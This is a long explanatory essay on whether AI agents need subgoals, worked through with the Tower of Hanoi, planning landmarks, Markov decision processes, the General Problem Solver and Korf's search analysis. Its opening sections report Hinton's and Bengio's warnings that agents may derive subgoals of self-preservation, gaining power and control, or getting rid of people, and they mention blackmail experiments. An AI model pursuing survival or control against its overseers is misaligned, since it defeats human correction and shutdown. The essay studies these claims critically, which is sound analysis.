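# Whether agents need intermediate goals to achieve complex objectives

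## The claim that agents need subgoals, and what it can mean

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to bring about some result, which is its final goal. A subgoal is a state the agent aims at because reaching it helps with the final goal. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, gave an example in One Decision's podcast interview *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025). He said that an AI given the goal of getting from Britain to North America can derive the goal of getting to an airport.

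Hinton warns about the same mechanism. At the AI for Good summit in July 2025, he said that to make an AI agent "you need to give it the ability to create subgoals". One obvious subgoal would be to get more power, because power helps the agent achieve its other goals, and another would be to survive, because the agent can't achieve anything if it is switched off. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) has the transcript. A month later he predicted that smart AI systems would "very quickly" develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control, as Rogelberg (2025) reports in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*. Most recently, and more bluntly, he said that even without a bad actor, an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", in an interview quoted by Ma (2026) in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*.

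Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, has a similar worry. He told the World Economic Forum at Davos in January 2026 that people normally set the goals, but "there are issues with how AI systems create their own sub-goals". Reaching a goal may take intermediate steps, and people cannot check every step when a system acts by itself in the world.

### Two claims that can come apart

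This line of thought combines a capability claim, that complex objectives need subgoals, with a danger claim, that an agent free to choose its subgoals will choose dangerous ones. If the capability claim is false, designers could leave subgoals out and lose nothing. If it is true and the danger claim is false, subgoals are just a useful piece of engineering. The hard case is that both are true, as Hinton believes, because the ability to set subgoals would then make an agent both useful and dangerous.

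An agent might need subgoals without needing to choose them. If a travel agent writes "Heathrow, 9 a.m." on an itinerary, the traveller will get to the airport without having worked out that step. Hinton says that an agent needs the ability to *create* subgoals, but the airport example does not show that an agent who needs subgoals must also be able to create them. The traveller doesn't even have to go through an airport, since ships also cross the Atlantic.

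The danger claim also involves two mechanisms. The first is reading a particular goal too literally. In the interview that Ma reports, Hinton imagines an AI with the task of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent one would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A "really smart" one would work out that the people who set the task wanted a better world to live in, and so probably did not intend that. On Hinton's account, more intelligence helps with this problem. The second mechanism is instrumental convergence, the idea that subgoals such as survival and control would help with almost any goal. A more intelligent agent would presumably be better at noticing this.

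### The Tower of Hanoi and the basic terms

The Tower of Hanoi is a better test case than crossing the Atlantic, which can be done in more ways than anyone can list. The puzzle, which the French mathematician Édouard Lucas published in 1883, is small enough to examine completely. It has three pegs, A, B and C, and n discs of different sizes. All the discs start on peg A with the largest at the bottom, and the player has to move them all to peg C. Each move takes the top disc from one peg and puts it on another peg, and no disc may sit on a smaller one.

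A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. In the puzzle, a state only needs to specify which peg each disc is on, because the size rule fixes the order on every peg. Each of the n discs can be on any of three pegs, so there are 3^n states. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, which here is a legal move. There are three legal moves in every state except the three states with the whole tower on one peg, where there are two.

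Let M(n) be the fewest moves needed to move n discs from one peg to another. The largest disc cannot leave A until the other n − 1 discs are stacked on a single other peg, which takes at least M(n − 1) moves. The largest disc then needs one move, and moving the others back on top of it takes M(n − 1) more. So M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, and since M(0) = 0, M(n) = 2^n − 1. Rittaud (2022) sets out this recursion in *Fibonacci-like sequences for variants of the tower of Hanoi* and notes that the shortest solution is unique and passes through 2^n of the 3^n states.

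| Discs | Fewest moves | States | Share of states on the shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 27 | 30% |
| 5 | 31 | 243 | 13% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 59,049 | 1.7% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 3,486,784,401 | 0.03% |

The legend that Lucas attached to the puzzle has 64 golden discs, and at one move a second the shortest solution would take about 585 billion years. According to *God numbers for Graphs, Games and Groups* (2026), no two positions are further apart than two full towers on different pegs, so no other start and goal would require more moves. A solution can also be much longer than necessary. Rittaud mentions one that visits every state exactly once, which with three discs takes 26 moves instead of seven. Whether an agent succeeds is therefore a separate question from how well it succeeds, and subgoals might matter for only one of them.

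A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state. For three discs, it could be a table with 27 rows, one for each state. A *reward* is a number that measures how well a learning agent is doing. The simplest scheme for the puzzle gives a reward of 1 when the tower stands on C and 0 otherwise. The *horizon* is the number of steps between a decision and the result by which people or a training process judge it. With ten discs and that simple reward, the opening move has a horizon of at least 1,023 steps.

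An agent can arrive at a policy in two main ways. If it has a *model*, meaning some way to predict which state will follow from a given state and action, it can plan. It computes where different sequences of moves would lead, then carries out one that ends with the tower on C. Planning uses computing time and memory. An agent without a model has to learn from experience. It makes moves, sees what happens, and adjusts its policy so that the moves that led to reward become more likely. This is reinforcement learning, and it uses up attempts. With ten discs, an agent that starts with random moves may take a very long time to reach the reward, and until then the reward gives it nothing to learn from. Many systems combine planning and learning. A subgoal could save computation for a planner or attempts for a learner, and there is no reason to expect the two savings to be the same size.

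### Four things that people call a subgoal

On the shortest route through the three-disc puzzle, just before the largest disc moves, that disc is alone on A, the two smaller ones are on B, and C is empty. This position, the halfway state, could be a "subgoal" in four different senses.

A subgoal may be only *a state the agent passes through*. An observer can establish that from a record of the moves without learning anything about how the agent works. For example, an agent can solve the three-disc puzzle in seven moves by following a rule. On every odd-numbered move, it moves the smallest disc one place along the cycle A to C to B to A. On every even-numbered move, it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disc where it is. The agent reaches the halfway state after the third move, though the rule contains no description of that state and no instruction to reach it.

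A subgoal may be *a state that the agent represents* with something inside it, such as a variable in a planning program, a pattern of activity in a neural network, or a sentence in a written plan. Hinton points out on One Decision that current chatbots do their step-by-step reasoning in English, where people can read it, and adds that he would not be surprised if they developed their own language for thinking. But representing a state is weaker evidence of a subgoal than it may seem, because a planner that searches through the puzzle represents the halfway state along with many states that it later discards, and a chess program represents positions in which it loses.

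A subgoal may be *a halfway state the agent aims at*. The agent then picks its moves because they lead to that state, and would pick other moves if that state were different. The definition at the start uses this sense, which takes no position on whether a machine has experiences. In the World Economic Forum interview, Bengio likewise says he would avoid talk of consciousness and thinks it is enough to understand that the systems have goals. Watching the agent may not show whether it is aiming for the halfway state, because a solver with no subgoals also passes through that state if it takes the shortest route.

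Finally, a subgoal may be *a state the agent itself chose to aim at*, one that no designer, trainer or user supplied. The danger claim depends on this sense, which is the hardest to establish because it concerns where an aim came from. Self-preservation, for example, could come from people or from the agent. Hinton says on One Decision that someone building a battle robot would want to give it goals like "don't get wiped out". A robot that protects itself for that reason is pursuing an aim that people gave it. Hinton gives a different account for language models, in which self-preservation is not an instinct and the system works out that it cannot get things done unless it survives.

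Bengio is less sure. He suggests that one reason for the self-preserving behaviour might be that developers first train these systems to imitate people, so the systems pick up human drives, including the wish not to die. He then says that they "might also" behave this way because almost any mission requires them to preserve themselves. The edited version of the interview by Pomeroy and Whiting (2026), *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably*, drops the "might also" and has him say outright that the mission is the reason. The hedge matters because a drive copied from human writing is not a subgoal under the definition above. It does not depend on being useful for the final goal, so taking away the agent's freedom to choose subgoals would not remove it.

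### Four senses of "necessary"

The capability claim is also ambiguous about what subgoals are necessary for. In its strongest version, they are necessary for any success at all, and a single counterexample defeats that. The 27-row table is a counterexample, at least if subgoals are things an agent aims at. Each row pairs a state with a move, and an agent that looks up its current state and makes the listed move will finish the puzzle from any starting position without needing to aim at the halfway state.

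The next version of the claim is that agents need subgoals to *find a solution with the computation available*, since somebody had to fill in the table. With 20 discs the table has about 3.5 billion rows. With 64 it has about 3.4 × 10^30, far more than any computer could store. An agent with unlimited computation might do without subgoals where a real one could not. However, the size of the table does not prove that a real agent needs subgoals, because the rule about the smallest disc fits in two sentences and also works for 64 discs (for an even number, the cycle runs the other way). How much an agent needs subgoals in this sense depends on whether the task has a regularity like that one and whether the agent can find it.

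Subgoals could also be necessary *for learning a solution from the data available*. An agent with plenty of computing power might still fail because it gets too few attempts or almost none of them end in reward. This problem is worse for a robot whose joints wear out than for a program that can play a million games overnight. Both this version of the claim and the one about computation are about how much data or computation an agent needs. They therefore require numbers, and the answer for a given task can change with the hardware or the training data.

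The last version of the claim is that an agent may need to form its own subgoals when nobody supplies them. The structure of the Tower of Hanoi is known, so a designer could tell the agent to gather the smaller discs on B. For a scientific project or a new business, the people who want the result may not know the steps in advance, which is perhaps why they wanted an agent. Hinton's remark about the ability to create subgoals is most plausible for tasks like these.

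Combining the four senses of "necessary" with the four senses of "subgoal" gives versions of the capability claim that range from a truism to something quite bold. The truism is that an agent must pass through some intermediate state to achieve any objective that takes more than one action. The claim that an agent must choose its own aims to succeed at all is false even for a child's puzzle. The versions worth arguing about lie in between, such as the claim that no agent will learn a certain task from the experience available unless it aims at intermediate states. It is easy to slide from one version to another. On One Decision, Hinton made the modest claim that an AI *can* derive the goal of getting to an airport. At AI for Good, he used the same example to support the much stronger claim that a designer *needs* to give an agent the ability to create subgoals.

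### The order of the checks

Anyone judging a particular agent should start by asking which states every successful solution to the task passes through, whatever the agent aims at, because answering this requires no access to the agent. The next questions are how much computation subgoals would save a planner, how many attempts they would save a learner, and whether agents that train with subgoals outperform agents that train without them. Language models need separate treatment, because a model that works through a problem in writing may produce intermediate results without aiming at any of them as states of the world. After that, it makes sense to examine trained agents for subgoals that nobody asked them to form.

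The danger claim comes after that, because it assumes that agents choose their own subgoals. The argument that this freedom leads to power-seeking needs to be checked for sound reasoning and then compared with what agents have done, including in the blackmail experiments that both Hinton and Bengio cite. The last question is the design decision of who sets the subgoals. There are options between full freedom and none. LeCun, for example, has proposed agents that pick their own subgoals within constraints that people build in.

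## Separate the states a task requires from the goals an agent holds

Some tasks require every successful agent to pass through certain states, regardless of its internal design. In automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with programs that compute sequences of actions, a landmark is a fact that every solution must make true. Landmarks are properties of the task, so they don't determine which goals an agent holds.

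### Landmarks

*Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011) describes a state as a set of facts, such as "disc 1 is on peg A". Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and specifies which facts it makes true and which it makes false. A task consists of the available actions, the facts that hold at the start and the goal facts, which must hold at the end. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one in which all the goal facts hold. A landmark is a fact that holds at some point in every plan, counting the start and the end.

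On this definition, every fact true at the start is a landmark (i = 0), and so is every goal (i = n). If a task has no solution, every fact is a landmark, because no plan exists to provide a counterexample. The interesting landmarks are those that are neither true at the start nor part of the goal.

Every solution to the Tower of Hanoi must pass through a state in which the largest disc is alone on one peg and all the others are on another. The largest disc has to move at least once, and *Generalizations of the Hanoi Towers Problem* explains that it can move only when it is alone on its peg and the peg it moves to is empty. The earlier formula for the fewest moves relied on this state.

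Not every solution passes through the halfway state, with the smaller discs on B and the largest on A. With three discs, a player could move the whole tower to B and then to C in 14 moves without reaching that state. But in every solution, the smaller discs are at some point together on either B or C while the largest is still on A. Planning researchers call this a disjunctive landmark, and *The LAMA Planner* (2014) also mentions landmarks of this kind. Anyone who identifies landmarks from the best known solution alone will tend to list states that only that solution needs.

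Finding landmarks can be hard. Hoffmann and his co-authors, building on their 2001 paper, prove that deciding whether a given fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the problem's description, however long the computation takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and no known method solves every case of them quickly. A fact L that is false at the start is a landmark exactly when the task has no solution once we remove every action that makes L true. So checking a single fact can be as hard as working out whether a planning task has any solution.

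This result concerns the worst case. The proof for the largest disc took a few lines, and many practical tasks have landmarks that are just as easy to spot. Hoffmann and colleagues use the fact that a landmark is typically a precondition shared by all the ways of achieving some later landmark. One can therefore work backwards from the goal and look for what every possible last step requires. Another quick check is to treat actions as if they never made anything false. If the task then has no solution without the actions that produce L, L must be a landmark. These shortcuts can miss landmarks, so finding none does not show that the task has none.

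An agent can pass through a landmark without aiming at it. In an example from Hoffmann and colleagues, block D sits on block C, and the goals are to have C on A and B on D. "Nothing is on C" is a landmark, since C cannot move until D is off it. A careless planner might immediately put B on D, which achieves one of the goals but wastes effort, because B must come off again before D can move. If the planner succeeds, it will still clear C at some point, because every successful plan includes that step, but it may never have treated a clear C as a goal.

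Hoffmann and colleagues also wrote a program that turns landmarks into subgoals and passes them to an ordinary planner a few at a time. *The LAMA Planner* calls these subgoals "intermediary goals". Without the program, any valid plan the same planner finds still goes through the same landmarks. The subgoals affect how long the planner takes to find a plan.

### The best policy can be a table

For a large class of tasks, an agent can act optimally by looking up its current state in a table and taking the action listed there. These tasks are finite Markov decision processes, which have finitely many states and actions, and in which the current state and action alone determine the reward and the probability of each next state. The agent discounts future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is at least 0 and less than 1. If the agent can always see the current state, there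 is a policy that assigns a single action to each state and is optimal from every starting state. Adding memory, random choices or subgoals cannot improve on this policy.

The proof starts from the value of a state, meaning the most discounted reward that an agent can expect from there:

V(s) = max over actions a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

Here R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum is over all possible next states. We can find the values by starting with any guess, computing the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to one set of values. The policy then lists, for each state, an action that achieves the maximum. Remembering the past can't improve on this policy, because the past affects what happens next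 only through the current state.

In the three-disc puzzle, suppose γ is 0.9 and the move that completes the tower earns a reward of 1. A state d moves from the goal has a value of 0.9^(d − 1). From the start, moving disc 1 to C leads to a state six moves from the goal, worth 0.59, while moving it to B leads to a state seven moves from the goal, worth 0.53. The row for the starting state therefore contains "disc 1 to C", and the same comparison fills in the other rows.

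Assigning values to states does not by itself give the agent subgoals. The halfway state is worth 0.73 and the start 0.53, which looks like a reason to aim for the halfway state, but the calculation assigns a value to every state, including those the agent should avoid. Once the table is complete, the agent can discard the values and make the same moves. An agent that keeps them and picks each move by comparing the next states is a borderline case, because it chooses moves for where they lead, but only one move ahead.

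The theorem guarantees that a table exists, but a real agent cannot use the table if it is too large for any computer to store, as with 64 discs, or if working it out takes too much computation. The theorem also assumes that the state contains everything relevant, so if there is a deadline, the state must include the time left. An agent that sees only part of the state may need memory. For example, a traveller who reads a gate number on a screen and later comes to an unmarked fork in the corridor cannot choose well from the view at the fork alone. The traveller could remember the number or keep track of how probable each possible state is. Both require memory, but needing memory is a weaker requirement than needing subgoals.

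### A rule for the Tower of Hanoi without goals

An agent can also do without the table by following the rule that alternates a cyclic move of disc 1 with the only other legal move. *The Tower of Hanoi and finite automata* (2009) attributes the strategy to R. Olive and notes that the direction of the cycle depends on the target peg as well as on the number of discs. With three discs it goes like this:

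| Move | Disc | From, to | Peg A | Peg B | Peg C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1, 2, 3 | | |
| 1 | 1 | A to C | 2, 3 | | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | A to B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | C to B | 3 | 1, 2 | |
| 4 | 3 | A to C | | 1, 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | B to A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | B to C | 1 | | 2, 3 |
| 7 | 1 | A to C | | | 1, 2, 3 |

The rule even stops by itself, because an eighth move would have to leave disc 1 in place, and no such move exists when the whole tower is on one peg. So the agent doesn't need a description of the finished tower. The designer used knowledge of the goal to choose the direction.

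The rule depends on whether the next move is odd or even. *Word calculus in the fundamental group of the Menger curve* (2013) gives a version that requires only the current position. Each disc moves in a fixed direction around the pegs, and discs of neighbouring sizes move in opposite directions. The player always moves the largest disc that can legally take its next step.

People also solve the puzzle in very different ways, which the psychologist Herbert Simon compared in a 1975 paper on the functional equivalence of problem-solving skills. According to Goldwater's summary in *Cognitive Modeling* (2010), Simon found four classes of strategy, which make different demands on the solver and differ in how well they extend to more discs. One breaks the problem into smaller towers and treats each as a subgoal. Two simpler ones move individual discs in response to features of the current position.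 The fourth is rote learning, which needs no goals during play, but memorising the seven moves for three discs doesn't help with four.

Even a strategy that responds to the current position may need to remember a subgoal. Fum and Del Missier, in *Adaptive Selection of Problem Solving Strategies*, programmed a simple version of Simon's perceptual strategy. It finds the next disc that should go to the target peg, clears smaller discs off that disc and off the target, and then moves it. But clearing one peg may fill the other. With two discs, a solver could put disc 1 on C to free disc 2, then move it back to A to free C, and repeat these moves forever. To get their version of the strategy out of such loops, Fum and Del Missier had to add a stack of subgoals, which the puzzle itself does not require.

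### Why an ideal reasoner could do without them

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that subgoals are a way to save computation. He describes an ideal decision-maker that has a list of actions, a list of outcomes, a value for each outcome, and the probability of each outcome given each action. If a sick sister lives with probability 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it, and her living is worth 1 and her dying 0, then the expected values of giving and withholding penicillin are 0.9 and 0.3. The decision-maker therefore gives her the penicillin without assigning any value to penicillin itself.

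If a task takes several steps, each "action" in the list can be a whole sequence. The three-disc puzzle has at most 1,458 legal sequences of seven moves. An ideal reasoner could predict where each sequence ends and choose one that leaves the tower on C. Its predictions would represent the halfway state, but it would give that state no value. Yudkowsky admits that this is an inefficient way to make real-world decisions, since the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length.

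He uses "instrumental value" to mean the value something has because of what it leads to. Instrumental values are useful when the world is regular enough to allow a shortcut in planning. If state B tends to lead to C however the agent gets to B, the agent can first find a way from B to C and then look for a way to B. Instrumental value is therefore "purely an aid to the efficient computation of plans", and an agent should ignore it where the regularity fails. For example, someone who wants to drive to the supermarket needs to get into the car, but wouldn't get in by tearing off the door with a steam shovel.

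I don't think this argument lets a designer leave subgoals out of a real system, and Yudkowsky does not claim that it does. His example takes the probabilities as given, whereas a real agent has to learn them and lacks the resources to predict the results of every sequence. The argument does show that an agent could, in principle, pursue a final goal without holding subgoals. It also implies that an agent's subgoals should change when its beliefs change, and an observer can check whether they do.

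### A test for holding a subgoal

Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), a work of philosophy, suggests further checks by comparing two bomber pilots. One bombs a school to terrorise the enemy into surrendering. The other bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill the children in the school next door. Both expect the deaths, but only the first intends them. The first pilot therefore has to work out how to bring the deaths about, and will reject any other plan that would cause the enemy to evacuate the school. The second has no reason to do either.

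Adapted to subgoals, this gives a test with three parts:

1. The agent picks actions that bring the state about, from a variety of starting positions.
2. When something blocks the usual route to the state, the agent finds another.
3. When the state no longer serves the final goal, the agent drops it.

The third part separates a subgoal from something the agent wants for its own sake. In Yudkowsky's example, a man pockets his car keys to go and buy chocolate, then takes them out again when he hears that the shop has none left, because he no longer needs them. Bengio suggests that language models may have copied a wish to survive from people. That wish could fail this part, since a model might want to survive for its own sake.

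The three-disc puzzle shows how the second part works. Suppose that after move 2 someone takes disc 1 from C and puts it on A, on top of disc 3. An agent that aims at the halfway state needs only to put disc 1 on B. Three agents without that aim respond as follows:

| Agent | Response | Moves to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating rule | Repeats a loop of six moves | Never finishes |
| Rule with a fixed direction for each disc | Returns to the start, then solves the puzzle | 12 |
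| Table with the best move for each state | Puts disc 1 on B at once | 5 |

The alternating rule fails, as one would expect of an agent that does not have the halfway state as a goal. The failure fits Chai and Railton's remark in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025) that wired-in behaviour may serve an agent well in recurring circumstances but makes it less flexible when they change.

### How the test can mislead

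The table passes because it responds to the disturbance exactly as an agent with the subgoal would. It would also pass the third part. If someone put disc 3 on C by hand while the other two were still on A, the table would give the three moves that take them straight to C. An observer could make the test harder by changing the target peg, but a table with 81 rows covers all three targets. Behaviour in a finite set of situations can never rule out a table. But each new situation the agent handles would require a longer table, which makes a table a less plausible explanation, particularly if nobody could have prepared the agent for that situation.

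The alternating rule can also mislead when disc 3 starts on C and the others on A. It gathers discs 1 and 2 on B, which the task doesn't require, and then moves disc 3 back to A. The agent is only alternating moves, but it looks as if it has come to value the position on B for its own sake.

An agent can also hold the subgoal and still fail the test. It may lack the skill to find another route, or no other route may exist. Bratman points out that intentions are normally stable, because people have limited time and can't constantly reconsider everything. An agent that holds subgoals to save computation may therefore be slow to notice when one becomes pointless.

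Even a complete record of successful moves may reveal very little about an agent's goals. VanLehn (1989), in *Rule acquisition events in the discovery of problem solving strategies*, reanalysed a recording from 1979 of a woman who thought aloud for 90 minutes while working on the five-disc puzzle. She solved it three times with exactly the same 31 moves, so her learning showed only in what she said. The first time, she mentioned goals such as getting disc 4 to peg B. Later she worked out which disc was blocking which, and by the end she was talking about moving whole pyramids of discs.

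Her first strategy was never to move the same disc twice in a row and never to move the smallest disc back to the peg it had just left. These two rules fix every move after the first, because they amount to the alternating rule. With the right opening move, they would have produced the same 31 moves without subgoals.

Errors can be more informative than perfect solutions, but they may not be enough either. Fum and Del Missier compared the errors of 31 students on eight four-disc problems with those of several simulated strategies. Among the students who were trying to use few moves, one strategy predicted the number of errors acceptably on all eight problems and another on five, so error counts did not distinguish them on those five. Asking people what they are aiming at is also problematic, since Fum and Del Missier cite evidence that people who talk while solving the puzzle perform differently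 from people who don't. Researchers can also examine and alter what happens inside a trained network.

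## Calculate what subgoals save in search

A planner with unlimited computing power would have no use for subgoals. When computing power is limited, the right subgoals can reduce a search from billions of positions to under a thousand, and the wrong ones can make it much longer. Any claim about how much subgoals shorten a search therefore has to specify which subgoals the planner uses and what it would have done without them.

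### Means-ends analysis in the General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon created the General Problem Solver, one of the earliest AI programs, in 1957. They meant it to work on any problem that someone could describe precisely enough. Its method, means-ends analysis, goes as follows:

1. Compare the current state with the goal and list the differences.
2. Pick the most important difference.
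3. Look up an action that reduces differences of that kind.
4. If the action is possible now, take it. If not, make its missing preconditions a subgoal and return to step 1 with that subgoal in place of the goal.
5. After reaching a subgoal, go back to the action that needed it. Stop when no differences from the final goal remain.

In the three-disc Tower of Hanoi, suppose the program treats the position of a larger disc as a more important difference. It first finds that disc 3 is on A and should be on C. Disc 2 is in the way, so the program sets the subgoal of moving disc 2 to B. Disc 1 blocks that move, so it sets a further subgoal of moving disc 1 to C. That move is legal, so the program makes it and then moves disc 2 to B. Disc 3 still can't go to C because disc 1 is there now, so the program moves disc 1 to B and disc 3 to C. Moving discs 2 and 1 to C the same way takes three more moves,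 for a total of seven, which is the minimum.

The program derives these subgoals itself from the preconditions of its actions, then pursues them. So the ability to create subgoals, which Hinton says an agent needs, is almost as old as AI. People still had to supply the table linking differences to actions and the order of importance. If the smallest disc came first in that order, the program would start by putting disc 1 on C and then have to move it away again. The General Problem Solver could solve small puzzles but not real-world problems, because the number of possible paths grew too quickly.

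### How much a good subgoal saves

In 1987 the computer scientist Richard Korf analysed how subgoals affect that growth. Suppose a planner has b choices at each step and the shortest solution takes d steps. Without guidance, it has to examine about b^d positions. If subgoals divide the solution into k equal segments, the planner can search each segment separately. Each search examines about b^(d/k) positions, so the total is about k·b^(d/k). The table shows the number of positions examined with three choices per step and a solution of 20 steps.

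| Subgoals on the way | Length of segments | Positions to examine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 3,486,784,401 |
| 1 | 10, 10 | 118,098 |
| 3, unevenly spaced | 2, 3, 5, 10 | 59,328 |
| 3, evenly spaced | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 972 |
| 19 | 1 each | 60 |

A single subgoal in the middle reduces the amount of search by a factor of almost 30,000. The longest segment accounts for nearly all of the remaining search, so using three unevenly spaced subgoals instead of one in the middle only cuts it by about half. When someone claims that an agent needs more subgoals, it's worth finding the longest stretch without one.

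Subgoals also save more search on longer tasks. With a subgoal every five steps, doubling the solution's length to 40 steps doubles the number of positions searched to 1,944. Without subgoals, that number rises to about 10^19.

Subgoals can save search even when they are often wrong. Suppose the planner guesses three evenly spaced subgoals, and each guess is right half the time, independently of the others. All three are then right in one try out of eight on average, so the planner would expect to search 8 × 972, or about 7,800, positions. Guessing would take less search than using no subgoals even if only one chain in three million were right. The planner must give up on a subgoal it hasn't reached within five steps, because otherwise one bad guess could use up all its time.

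The calculation assumes that the subgoals lie on a path to the goal, as landmarks do, and that the planner can achieve them in the order given without having to undo one to achieve the next. It also leaves out the work of finding the subgoals, which may require its own search.

### Subgoals that undo each other

In his PhD research, Gerald Sussman described a three-block problem that breaks these assumptions. Blocks A and B are on the table, and C is on A. The planner can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on it. The goals are to have A on B and B on C. Planners of the early 1970s typically treated these as two subgoals and finished one before starting the other.

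| Move | Starting with "A on B" | Starting with "B on C" | Shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C to table | B onto C | C to table |
| 2 | A onto B | B to table | B onto C |
| 3 | A to table | C to table | A onto B |
| 4 | B onto C | A onto B | |
| 5 | A onto B | A to table | |
| 6 | | B onto C | |
| 7 | | A onto B | |

In the first column, the planner achieves "A on B" with its second move, then has to take A off again because it can't move B from under A. In the second column, it achieves "B on C" immediately, but A is now at the bottom of the pile. It takes the pile apart and puts A on B, but then has to take A off again before it can move B onto C. The shortest plan starts on the first goal by clearing A, switches to the second, and then returns to the first.

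Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, calls a set of subgoals serializable if the planner can achieve them in some order without violating an earlier one. Sussman's two subgoals are not serializable, but Korf points out that the trouble comes from the choice of subgoals, not from stacking blocks itself. If we add "C on the table" as the first subgoal, the planner can build the tower from the bottom up without undoing anything.

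Rubik's Cube is harder to solve with serializable subgoals. The natural subgoals are to get each small piece into its correct position and orientation, but every published solution Korf knew of temporarily disturbs pieces that are already right. He notes that one could define a serializable sequence by making each subgoal "one move closer to the solution", but this is useless in practice because the planner would need an exhaustive table of distances to check whether it had achieved each one.

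Korf also checked whether some simple measure of progress could guide the search instead. He used the 2 × 2 × 2 version of the cube, which has 3,674,160 states, so he could calculate the exact distance of every state from the solution. The average is 8.76 moves and the maximum is 11. He tried four measures, including the number of pieces in the right place and the total distance of the pieces from where they belong. None of them picked out a group of states that was even one move closer than average. The states that looked nearest to the solution were further away than average.

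Korf's answer was to let the planner temporarily undo subgoals it had already achieved. His program searches for macros, which are fixed sequences of moves that the planner treats as single actions. A macro may disturb the finished pieces along the way, but it ends with all of them back in place and one more piece correct. The program then solves the cube one piece at a time, using one macro for each. In the worst case, the solution is as long as the shortest one multiplied by the number of subgoals. Finding all the macros takes about as much time as solving a single cube without them, so the method saves time when there are many cubes to solve.

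### When the planner keeps a record of visited states

The b^d estimate counts sequences of moves, but many sequences lead to the same state. A planner that records the states it has visited can avoid exploring any of them twice. The shortest solution to the seven-disc Tower of Hanoi has 127 moves. With about three choices per move, a planner without a record faces some 4 × 10^60 sequences. But the puzzle has only 3^7 = 2,187 states, so a planner with a record never has to explore more than that.

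Suppose both planners are given the halfway state as a subgoal, 63 moves from the start and 64 from the goal. The search size for the planner without a record falls by a factor of almost 10^30, to about 4.6 × 10^30. The planner with a record still visits around 2,000 states in total, because it has to explore most of the puzzle anyway. The value of the same subgoal therefore depends almost entirely on how the planner searches.

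A record helps less when the puzzle has too many states to store. The standard Rubik's Cube has about 4 × 10^19, and Korf calculates that a computer examining a million states a second would need an average of 700,000 years to find a solution by brute force. An estimate of what subgoals will save should therefore start with the number of move sequences and the number of distinct states. The smaller number is a fairer baseline if the computer has enough memory for the record.

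### Abstraction can make planning slower

A planner can generate subgoals by abstraction. It ignores some facts, solves the simplified problem, and uses the states along that solution as subgoals for the full problem. Someone planning a trip from Leeds to Boston might first decide only which cities to travel through, then work out how to get from the station to the airport. A planner can use many levels of detail, with each level supplying subgoals for the more detailed one below.

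Knoblock (1991), in *Search reduction in hierarchical problem solving*, proved that under certain assumptions this method reduces the search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution, the same saving as in the example with a subgoal every five steps. One assumption is that the planner never has to throw away an abstract plan because it can't fill in the details. According to *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning*, the assumptions would be difficult to guarantee in general.

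Bad subgoals can waste a great deal of time. Bäckström and Jonsson (1995) proved this in *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient*, using a family of problems that one can picture as rows of switches. There are n switches in n/2 pairs, one pair above another, and all start off. The goal is to turn on both switches in the top pair. The planner can always flip the switches in the bottom pair. In every other pair, it can flip the left switch only when both switches in the pair below are off, and the right switch only when both are on.

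In the quick solution, the planner first turns on the left switch in the top pair, since everything below it is off. It then turns on the pair below by the same method, and finally the right switch. If L(n) is the number of moves for n switches, then L(n) = 2 + L(n − 2). Since L(2) = 2, L(n) = n, or one move per switch.

But if the abstract plan turns on the right switch first, the planner must turn on the pair below, flip the right switch, and then turn the pair below off again before it can flip the left one. This happens at every level, so L(n) = 2 + 2L(n − 2), which gives 2^(n/2 + 1) − 2 moves.

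| Switches | Moves with left switch first | Moves with right switch first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 62 |
| 20 | 20 | 2,046 |
| 40 | 40 | 2,097,150 |

Both orders satisfy the assumption that the planner can always fill in the details of an abstract plan. The hierarchical planner succeeds with either one, but with the bad order it takes exponential time and finds an extremely long solution. Bäckström and Jonsson also proved that SNLP, a planner with no hierarchy, can solve these problems in polynomial time using a standard rule of preferring actions already in its plan. Alpine, Knoblock's program for generating abstraction hierarchies, may pick either order arbitrarily. No fast method can always pick the order that allows the shortest plan unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

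The switches are an artificial worst case, and Bäckström and Jonsson acknowledge that abstraction has sped up planning considerably on some test problems. They also describe a 1994 average-case analysis by Bacchus and Yang, which varies the probability that the planner can fill in an abstract plan at the next level. The search is short when this probability is close to 1, and also when it is close to 0, presumably because hopeless plans then fail early. In between, the search is much longer and can be somewhat longer than a search without abstraction.

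Whether abstraction helps also depends on how good the ordinary search is. Abstraction is the most important method in model checking, which searches a model of a system for errors, but Hoffmann and Sabharwal argue in *Friends or Foes?* that it is unlikely to be as successful in planning. Model checkers have traditionally searched blindly, whereas modern planners estimate which states are closest to the goal. Planners therefore search fewer unnecessary states, which leaves less for abstraction to save.

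### Width before and after a split

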